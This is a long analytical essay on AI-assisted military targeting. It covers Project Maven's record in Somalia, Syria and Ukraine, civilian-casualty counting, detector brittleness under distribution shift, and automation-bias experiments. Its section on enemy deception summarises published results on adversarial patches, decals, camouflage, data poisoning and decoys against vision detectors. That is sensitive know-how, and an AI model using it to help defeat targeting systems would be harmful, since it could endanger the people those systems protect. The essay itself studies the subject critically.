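Engineers check a detector against "ground truth", the correct answer established in some other way. A hospital can establish it with a biopsy, but an air force often destroys the object it would need to examine, in a place its investigators cannot or do not visit. It learns even less about the objects that the software did not flag, because nobody goes back to look for missed targets among them.

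When investigators count the dead, they may count them wrongly. In April 2018 an American missile hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia, and the military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". The dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, according to 1619 Education, which describes a formerly secret review of the strike. The analysts had disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people it held. If a force records such deaths as successes, it counts false positives as correct identifications, and software trained on those records will learn the mistake.

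Official and outside counts of civilian deaths can differ greatly. By 2020 US Africa Command had admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, while Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, put the likely number at between 71 and 139. Official figures may also come late. The United States did not accept until August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

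In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

### Somalia before and after Maven

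The fullest outside attempt to measure AI's effect on civilian harm is Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which The Intercept and Airwars jointly published in November 2026. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia with those in the two years after. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson's book on the project. The first three rows below give figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

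| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in deaths per strike accounts for roughly 19 more. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

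The data also cannot show which strikes used Maven. The Airwars version of the analysis, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), acknowledges that this information remains classified, and the analysis calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The software may have done little at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson also reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent, but these figures are not specific to Somalia.

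The rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. So the surge began about eight months before Maven arrived, and the looser rules already applied during a large part of the "before" period. Comparing only those eight months with the months after December would be cleaner, but would include very few strikes.

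The death counts are hard to reconcile. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet Airwars' minimum for the whole period from 2007 was 71 in 2020, and a later one, which Common Dreams cites, was 92. The new analysis seems to include reports that those totals left out. If it used the same rules for both periods, the comparison may still be valid, but the absolute numbers are less certain than they appear.

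Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven made targeting less accurate. A faster search for targets may have contributed to the rise in strikes, and more strikes could harm more civilians even if the error rate stayed the same. But the new rules could also explain the rise.

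### The van at Barisha

Maven's contribution can be easier to see in a single strike. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

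The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the only survivor, says they were farm labourers and his friends were driving him home from an olive press. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the attack from a confidential military report. At 11.26 pm troops saw the van turn towards the compound. It drove 165 metres along the road before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 24 kilometres an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react. The aircraft then hit the van, and forces fired again at the men as they fled. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

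The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR found no evidence for this in the file beyond the troops' split-second assessment. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. They apparently never contacted Barakat. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting (Connecticut Public, 2024) but never released the results.

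If Barakat is telling the truth, the attack was a grave misidentification, even though Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. People then decided what the detection meant. Barisha would count as a success in a test that scored only object labels, and an advocate could cite it as a case of AI detecting something people had overlooked. No one can know whether the van would have escaped attack without the detection, since it was driving towards troops who might have noticed it anyway.

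### The case that AI improves accuracy

The best direct evidence for AI is that it sometimes detects what people miss. Kraus reports that during one live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The same ability could reveal a child beside a target. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians whom an American drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

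These last two claims are guesses about what software would have done. In Kabul, the military had misidentified its target. Software that applied the label "car" would not have corrected that, but software that spotted other people nearby might have. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes includes no error rates.

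Advocates of AI-assisted identification have a better argument when they point to human mistakes. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) lists the Kabul strike and others, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 staff and patients. The analysts at El Buur could not count the passengers in one vehicle. An AI system that makes many errors might still do better than that, and one that makes different mistakes from people would be valuable alongside them even if it were no more accurate on its own.

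Maven's work for Ukraine looks like its most successful early use. Bateman and Manson recount that engineers retrained the algorithms overnight on the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and that the 18th Airborne Corps passed the Ukrainians 267 possible targets on its busiest day. But a very high share of the objects in a military column are real targets, which makes false identifications less likely, and the count does not show how many of the 267 were real.

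### What a fair test would need

Medical studies offer a model for measuring errors in targeting, because researchers can establish the correct diagnosis. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' diagnoses with known correct ones. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone were right 63 per cent of the time, and those who saw its prediction 53 per cent. When the system withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong, accuracy was 62 per cent, though this increased missed diagnoses overall. The study measured the accuracy of people using the software, which is also the relevant measure for targeting.

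A military version would give the same recorded cases to teams with and without AI, under the same rules and time limits, and count both false positives and missed targets. The cases would need a realistic base rate of targets, since a test set full of launchers would make the software look more accurate than it is. They would also need known answers about whether people were fighters, not just whether an object was a van. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports part of such a comparison, in which people received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst in a hypothetical target-identification task.

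Testing in a real war is harder but possible. A force could give some units the software before others while keeping the rules of engagement the same, log every flag, including those that staff dismissed, and have independent investigators examine the results. The test would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. The Somalia analysis has 217 strikes in total.

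The war with Iran involved more than enough strikes for such a comparison, but the United States may lack records of which ones used AI. An American official said that computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Those strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command later said that it "did not know" about AI's use in them, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026).

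## Failure outside tested conditions and under enemy deception

Even if a force kept perfect records of its detector's mistakes, it would know the error rate only for the places, seasons and enemies in those records. The next war may take place in a different landscape, and the enemy may disguise lorries as launchers. In either case the detector will probably make mistakes more often than the recorded rate, and operators may see no sign of this on their screens.

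### Why accuracy does not travel

Engineers train a detector to find missile launchers by running it on thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They don't give it a definition of a launcher, so it picks up whatever patterns separate launchers from other things in those pictures. These may include the outline of a missile tube, but also the colour of the sand or the length of the shadows at the hour when the drones usually flew. It makes no difference which patterns the detector relies on while new pictures resemble the old ones, but if it relies on the colour of the sand, it may fail once snow covers the ground.

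Computer scientists call such a change distribution shift, and brittleness is the sharp loss of performance that can follow. The usual test does not reveal brittleness because engineers test the detector on pictures set aside from the same collection they use for training, so a detector trained without pictures of snow is also tested without them.

Project Maven's models repeatedly struggled in unfamiliar conditions. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that their success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after Maven arrived there, it still produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed, equivalent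 to 4,000 in a sector 20 kilometres on each side.

In the best-known comparison with people, from early 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, or 30 per cent on a snowy day, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *Project Maven How US AI System Failed to Change Ukrainian Conflict* (2024). These figures are out of date, since they describe software that is nearly three years old. They also seem to count only real tanks, which leaves out any lorries that the software mistook for tanks.

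Older figures are even harder to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Defense One put Maven's accuracy at about 80 per cent a week after its first combat trials began. By Kraus's account, however, more than half of its early detections were wrong. The gap may be another effect of rare targets. Maven could also detect objects much faster than people when conditions suited it. In one test on recorded drone video, it detected a shepherd in less than a second, while the analyst who had watched the original feed had needed 40 seconds.

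### What newer tests show

Detectors have improved since then, but they still do much worse in unfamiliar conditions. Working at TNO, a Dutch research institute, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three collections of drone footage, then tested it on two new collections. One was similar to the training images. In the other, the drones flew at only 5 to 20 metres, so the vehicles looked larger and were seen from a different angle.

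The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding vehicles, raising few false alarms and drawing its boxes tightly. (A score of 50 does not mean that it found half the vehicles.)

| Local pictures added to the training data | Familiar footage | Similar new footage | Very different new footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary photographs, turned grey | 62.9 or more | 59.3 | 33.7 |
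| Artificial infrared made from photographs | 62.9 or more | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Real infrared | 63.8 | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The detector's score fell by more than half in the new place without any enemy interference, and real local pictures then doubled it. Anyone buying such a system should look most closely at the scores on familiar footage, because they barely changed. A commander who saw only those scores could not tell a detector that would score 25.6 in the new place from one that would score 52.3.

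Grey photographs contain no information about heat, yet they provided about half of the possible gain on the similar footage and nearly a third on the very different footage. Unfamiliar angles, sizes and backgrounds therefore caused part of the problem.

That experiment used ordinary traffic. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors in conditions closer to war. The team, from European research institutes and arms makers, used new footage of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks, in Norwegian snow and French rain. Only the project's partners hold the footage, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

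The best detector scored only 29.3 on a lenient version of the measure. On the stricter version, no detector scored above 10 for small objects (those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels) in aerial images. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9.

Some of these scores understate how well the detectors worked. Models trained on civilian pictures sometimes drew a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, which counted against them even though they had found the tank. But the test also put tanks, vans and cars into one class, so a detector only had to find a vehicle, which is much easier than working out whether it is a lawful target. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military pictures is "still crucial". Armed forces that have such pictures should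 do better than these scores suggest, at least where they took the pictures.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports the worst drop. One model's score for matching a target's exact pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.608 on one collection of images to 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

### Why testing cannot cover a battlefield

Testing in more conditions can only partly solve this problem, because there are too many to cover. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists conditions that a robust system has to handle, including changes in a target's pose and shape, objects that partly hide it, image noise, jamming, deliberate interference, new sensors and new kinds of target. If ten such factors could each take five values, there would be nearly ten million combinations.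 Testers can choose a sensible sample, but only from factors they have thought of, and few would have thought to include images of tanks without turrets.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), turns this into advice for commanders. Two of the questions it recommends they ask concern scope and data.

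A system's scope is the set of uses and conditions for which somebody has shown that it works. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Changes over time can also cause failures. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance getting worse. Anyone would notice the mistake when early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses. But if a detector misses half the launchers because of snow, the map shows fewer launchers and gives no sign that any are missing.

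An AI system's training data may not justify its conclusions. Enemies work hardest to hide their rarest and most valuable weapons, so engineers have the fewest pictures of the weapons commanders most want to find. According to the review of Manson's book, a single algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images, and when Maven's staff tried to build one for hunting submarines, they discovered that the navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. Data can also be lopsided. If one sensor floods the system with reports from one valley, that valley may look more important than it is.

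Simulated pictures can fill some gaps. Probasco and colleagues think simulation works best for missiles, tanks, planes and ships, because engineers understand their physics and can check it. Simulation is much weaker for human decisions, because nobody has a reliable model of how a frightened launcher crew behaves.

Defenders of military AI can reply that engineers can retrain software faster than armies can retrain people. The overnight retraining of Maven for Ukraine supports this argument. Bateman and Manson recount that Maven was not at first adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Over 2021 and 2022, the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

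Overnight retraining is a good solution for a force that has satellites overhead, fast connections and people to label the pictures. It is less helpful in the first days of a war, before anyone has local data, or on a weapon that has lost contact with its base. It also requires somebody to notice the failure. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not yet succeeded on the drones the Pentagon is developing for a war in the Pacific, partly because engineers found it hard to fit the software to many different aircraft.

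Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to treat permission to use a system as temporary. A commander would set conditions for the system's use in advance, withdraw permission when the situation changes, and keep records of how the system performs. Units would have to show frequently, if not continuously, that they can still use it properly. CSET's summary of the work adds that forces should prepare to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. Such checks would take time and staff, and a force is likely to have the least of both when the front is moving and it most needs the checks.

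### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Testing a detector in snow or other bad weather may reveal little about how it will cope with deception, because an enemy deliberately looks for the changes that confuse it most.

The oldest method of deception is the decoy, an object that resembles a target. False signals deceive other sensors, for example by imitating the radio traffic of a headquarters that is somewhere else. Both give false evidence to software that is working as designed.

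An enemy can also attack the software itself. In data poisoning, the enemy slips false or mislabelled examples into the training data so that the detector learns the wrong patterns. An adversarial image contains a pattern that makes a trained classifier give the wrong answer, although a person would see nothing strange, or only an odd paint job. This is possible because the classifier relies on patterns that people do not use.

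Decoys also change the base rate. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, the detector raised 288 flags, of which 31 per cent were correct. If the enemy adds 300 decoys that trigger the detector as often as real launchers do, the decoys produce another 270 flags, and the share of all flags that are correct falls to 16 per cent.

Without decoys, checking every flag with a radar whose errors were independent of the camera's had raised the share of launchers among confirmed objects to 95 per cent. With decoys, the share depends on how well they are built. If they fool the radar as often as they fool the camera, it is only about 25 per cent. If the radar treats them like any other harmless object, it is about 90 per cent. A cheap decoy that fools only cameras therefore does little harm to a force that has a good radar and time to use it.

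### Altered appearances in the open air

In the many published tests of adversarial patterns, success rates can be very high. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage clothing intended to hide a person from detectors. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time against the detector its designers had trained it on, and between 40 and 96 per cent of the time against seven others. The researchers also used a drone to film a person wearing the printed clothes, and reported that the camouflage still worked when the pose, angle and distance changed.

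The viewing angle matters in most of these experiments. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches in front of cameras, with 20 trials for each distance and angle. The patches worked best from straight ahead and less well from 30 degrees to either side. With so few trials, even a patch that succeeded every time could have a true success rate as low as about 86 per cent.

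Vehicles seen from above are closer to the military problem, and in the best evidence on them, the attempt to deceive the detector mostly failed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a test of printed decals on real vehicles filmed from almost directly overhead. The detector found the undecorated vehicles in 23 of 24 frames, so it was working properly. The decals never hid a vehicle in the 21 trials at the main range of heights. They succeeded once, in a frame filmed from the closest distance.

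The decals may still work occasionally, even though they failed 21 times in a row. If their true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 straight failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.133, the upper limit the researchers give. Their simulations had predicted a success rate of 0.121 from that angle, which would produce 21 straight failures about 7 per cent of the time. The test is therefore consistent with the simulated rate, but it shows that the decals are not a dependable way to hide.

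Simulations can make camouflage against AI detectors look more effective than physical tests do. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested painted vehicles in a driving simulator and found that the camouflage worked better as the camera moved higher, because features that helped the detector recognise a car were no longer visible. But the simulated camera stayed within 15 metres, and the test didn't require printing the camouflage. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) sets out a more demanding trial, with patches on and around real vehicles, parked and moving, in sun and shade, and cameras at about 40 and 60 metres, though military drones often fly far higher.

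Adversarial patterns seem to be brittle for the same reason as the detectors they attack. Designers optimise them against particular software and conditions, and they work less well when either changes. A launcher crew would not know which detector the enemy was using, or whether engineers had recently retrained it. A conventional decoy is less sensitive to such changes, because an object shaped like a launcher will probably look like one to most detectors and to people. Armed forces may have had better results with adversarial patterns and kept those results secret.

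### Does AI help the hider or the finder?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help deception more than detection. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) use the term "fog of war machine" for software that plans deception automatically. They write that past deception was haphazard, even when it succeeded, as when British planners in the Second World War convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais. Software could coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real units, and keep adjusting them. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's later book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, stresses that the term refers to a whole system of deception that combines several technologies.

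Geist and Blumenthal mainly argue that the hiders know more than the finders. The hiders know where their own launchers are and can study them at leisure, so they can build an accurate model of what the enemy will see. The finders have to build their model from incomplete data, some of which the hiders may have planted. A program for spotting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, but the hiders can limit those or mix false signals into their real traffic. The hiders may also succeed without making the enemy believe anything false, if they make the data too ambiguous for software or people to interpret.

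Lin explains in another review, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2025), that Geist's 2023 book applies the argument to nuclear forces. One of the book's two reasons why more sensors will not lift the fog of war is that those searching for the forces need a theory of which data to distrust. They cannot get this theory from the data alone, because any data that supported it might also be false.

The other reason is mathematical. Suppose three sensors each report ten vehicles in a valley, and software has to decide which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the first two lists, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. If the enemy adds ten decoys, so that each list has 20 entries, the number of ways to match all three rises to about 6 × 10³⁶. Quick methods can always find the best match for two lists without trying every possibility, but nobody knows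 a method that is quick in every case for three or more. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. Burdette, Geist and five co-authors repeat the point in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they argue that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time to be useful.

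Other analysts expect detection to beat concealment. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who worries that ubiquitous sensors and software that analyses their data could expose even mobile missiles and submarines. Paul Bracken, a scholar of strategy, expects a "synergistic effect" from combining many kinds of sensor. Their case is strongest when the sensors measure different things. A convincing decoy launcher must then look right, give off heat in the right places, reflect radar properly and move along plausible roads, and each requirement makes it more expensive. A report on deception in Ukraine by New America, a Washington research organisation, reflects both possibilities, that technology will favour detection and that it will favour deception. It lists AI, drones, commercial sensors and networks among six technologies that affect deception.

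Lin points out that the book's mathematical argument applies to the worst case. Ordinary battlefield problems may be much easier to solve, and software can often find an answer close enough to the best one with little computing. But approximate methods rely on assumptions about the problem, and Geist and Blumenthal expect deceivers to look for situations that violate those assumptions. A worst case that would almost never happen by chance becomes more likely when an enemy is trying to create it.

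The share of targets an attacker must find may matter more than either argument. If a country has a 95 per cent chance of locating each of an enemy's 50 nuclear launchers, independently of the others, its chance of locating all 50 is only about 8 per cent. A surprise attack meant to disarm the enemy would therefore probably leave at least one launcher able to fire back. In a conventional war, finding 95 per cent of the launchers would be a major success, so Geist's case is more convincing for nuclear deterrence than for a campaign against air defences and factories. His case also rests more on theory and history than on trials of such machines.

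Deception can affect the finders even when it does not fool them. Geist and Blumenthal expect governments that know they may be looking at fakes to feel less secure, stay on alert longer, and find it harder to trust evidence that an opponent is being open.

### When a deceived enemy strikes civilians

In July 2026 Gary Corn, a law professor and former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, described a hypothetical case in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. A force uses a fog-of-war machine to convince the enemy's systems, through false signals, that its troops are somewhere else. Civilians happen to be at the false location, and the enemy bombs them. Corn asks who is legally responsible.

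Deceiving the enemy is generally lawful, within narrow limits, but it can endanger civilians, and this risk is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Any German shells aimed at the dummies could have hit the people who lived there.

One possible test of responsibility is who controls the weapon. Corn cites Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a set of rules compiled by experts, under which a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control that person has and for how long. A force that hijacks an enemy missile and steers it into a hospital is responsible for the attack. Responsibility is much less clear if the force only diverts the missile from its own troops and the missile hits a house. If a weapon crashes while both sides are struggling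 for control of it, the manual says it may be impossible to assign responsibility.

Corn thinks it would be much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control. The enemy's officers still choose to attack and have a duty to check the target. Shifting legal responsibility to the deceiver might excuse them from checking, which is a strong reason not to extend the control test to decoys.

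But the manual suggests that the deceiver may still be responsible for foreseeable harm to civilians, under the general duty to take precautions. A force can often choose where to place a fake launcher, and one in an empty field may fool the enemy as well as one beside a clinic. If software chooses the location, someone must have instructed it to avoid the clinic. Corn leaves open what precautions the law requires here, and who is responsible when an AI agent invents a deception that its users did not expect.

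He also suggests that armed forces may have a duty to check where their targeting software's data came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, because they now know that enemies will try to deceive the software. An officer who bombs a false launcher could then have to explain why both the officer and the force trusted the signal.

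## Opaque recommendations and the people who rely on them

A targeting screen shows few of the reasons behind a recommendation, so an officer who has to explain why they trusted one may have little to say. The officer typically sees a box around a vehicle, perhaps with a score of 0.90, or the vehicle ranked fourth on a list. The officer can't see whether the detector reacted to a missile tube or to the netting over it, whether the record of the building next door is a week or ten years old, or how often the software has mistaken similar lorries for launchers.

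These gaps have different causes. The force knows when a satellite took a picture and could print the date beside the box. Past errors are harder to show because the force often never learns of them. The features the detector used are the hardest to show, because a modern detector turns an image into a score through millions of small calculations. An engineer who can print every number may still be unable to say which ones correspond to a missile tube.

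Staff work had gaps before AI too, but the people who assembled the picture often knew where the gaps were. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) describes how software now sorts and correlates the data, while people interpret the result. When software matches radio intercepts to drone footage, the officer who receives the matches does not know that one of them was a guess, which an analyst who had done the matching by hand would know.

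### What a commander needs to understand

People who say that commanders must "understand" an AI system may mean any of three things. One is knowing in general how such systems work, such as that a detector learns from labelled pictures and may fail in snow. Another is being able to predict what a particular system will do, such as fire if someone flips a certain switch. The third is having an explanation for a single output, such as why a detector drew a box around a particular lorry.

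A person can have one of these without the others. Most drivers can predict what the brake pedal will do without knowing how hydraulics work, and the engineer who built a detector may be unable to explain one of its mistakes.

A commander who authorises a system mainly needs to predict its behaviour, including its failures. An explanation seems more useful to an officer deciding on a single strike, but that officer often needs independent evidence more. If a second drone can look under the netting, the officer has much less need to know why the software marked a target there. Pfaff similarly argues that past performance is a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies objects, because operators can check the sensor data for a tank.

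This approach works much less well for plans and for estimates of what an enemy intends. Nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, and Pfaff points out that even the outcome may not show whether it was a good plan, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a chance correlation can succeed. An officer then has to judge the recommendation by its reasons, which opaque software does not provide.

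### Explanations that mislead

Developers have built tools that are supposed to give the reasons for a detector's score. Some colour the parts of an image that most affected the score, and language models can write a justification in plain English. But many of these tools infer the reasons indirectly. They may, for example, fit a simpler model that imitates the detector on similar images, then report what mattered to the simpler model. If the imitation is poor, the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it gives reasons the detector did not use.

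Suppose an explanation tool highlights a vehicle's missile tube, but the detector actually responded to churned-up sand beside the vehicle. The officer sees a reason that would be convincing if a human analyst gave it, and approves the strike. Even an accurate explanation of what the detector responded to can mislead the officer, because a decoy also has a missile tube.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of AI output can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best prompted users to think critically about the output and verify it independently.

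The earlier example of 288 flagged objects, 90 of them launchers, shows why extra trust can do harm. If an explanation tool persuades officers to accept another tenth of all the flags, right or wrong, they will accept 9 more launchers and about 20 more harmless objects. A useful tool has to make officers better at telling the two apart, and a survey of whether they find the explanations helpful does not test that.

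### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction. Failing to look for a launcher because the software missed it is an error of omission, while bombing a lorry that the software wrongly flagged is an error of commission. Most experiments study errors of commission.

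Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, viewing a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds in each.

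After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so the advised answer should have differed from theirs in about half the rounds. They therefore switched to the advised answer in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements.

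Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so even the most knowledgeable group included few real experts. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because some people who switched were correcting a mistake.

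People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in a simulated drone war. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

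| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that answered in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and so uninformative.

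This is less irrational than it looks. Participants were about 55 per cent confident in their first answers and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is nearly guessing and thinks a partner is more capable should often take the partner's advice. Their mistake was to think the robot capable without evidence, even though they had been warned that it could be wrong. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human.

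Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification. They suggest that software could make people deliberate before seeing its advice, or give advice only on request. Deliberating first may help, but participants in both studies committed to an answer before they heard the advice, and many still abandoned their answer afterward.

### Why better software can make checking worse

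Real operators use the same system hundreds of times, so they have time to form habits. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages until the operator pressed "P" to proceed. Most of the messages meant nothing, so operators learned to restart the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator kept restarting it during a real malfunction and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

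Those operators learned to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms, but people can also become careless when a system is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

Better software can still be worth having even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch half the errors, so 5 get through. If an improved version is wrong in 1 of every 100 cases and users catch only a tenth of its errors, 0.9 get through. But users would then provide little protection if enemy action or the weather pushed the error rate back up to 10 in 100. Nine errors would get through, almost twice as many as before the improvement.

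### Cadets and the rejection of good advice

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and a third researcher gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It calls the result the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population".

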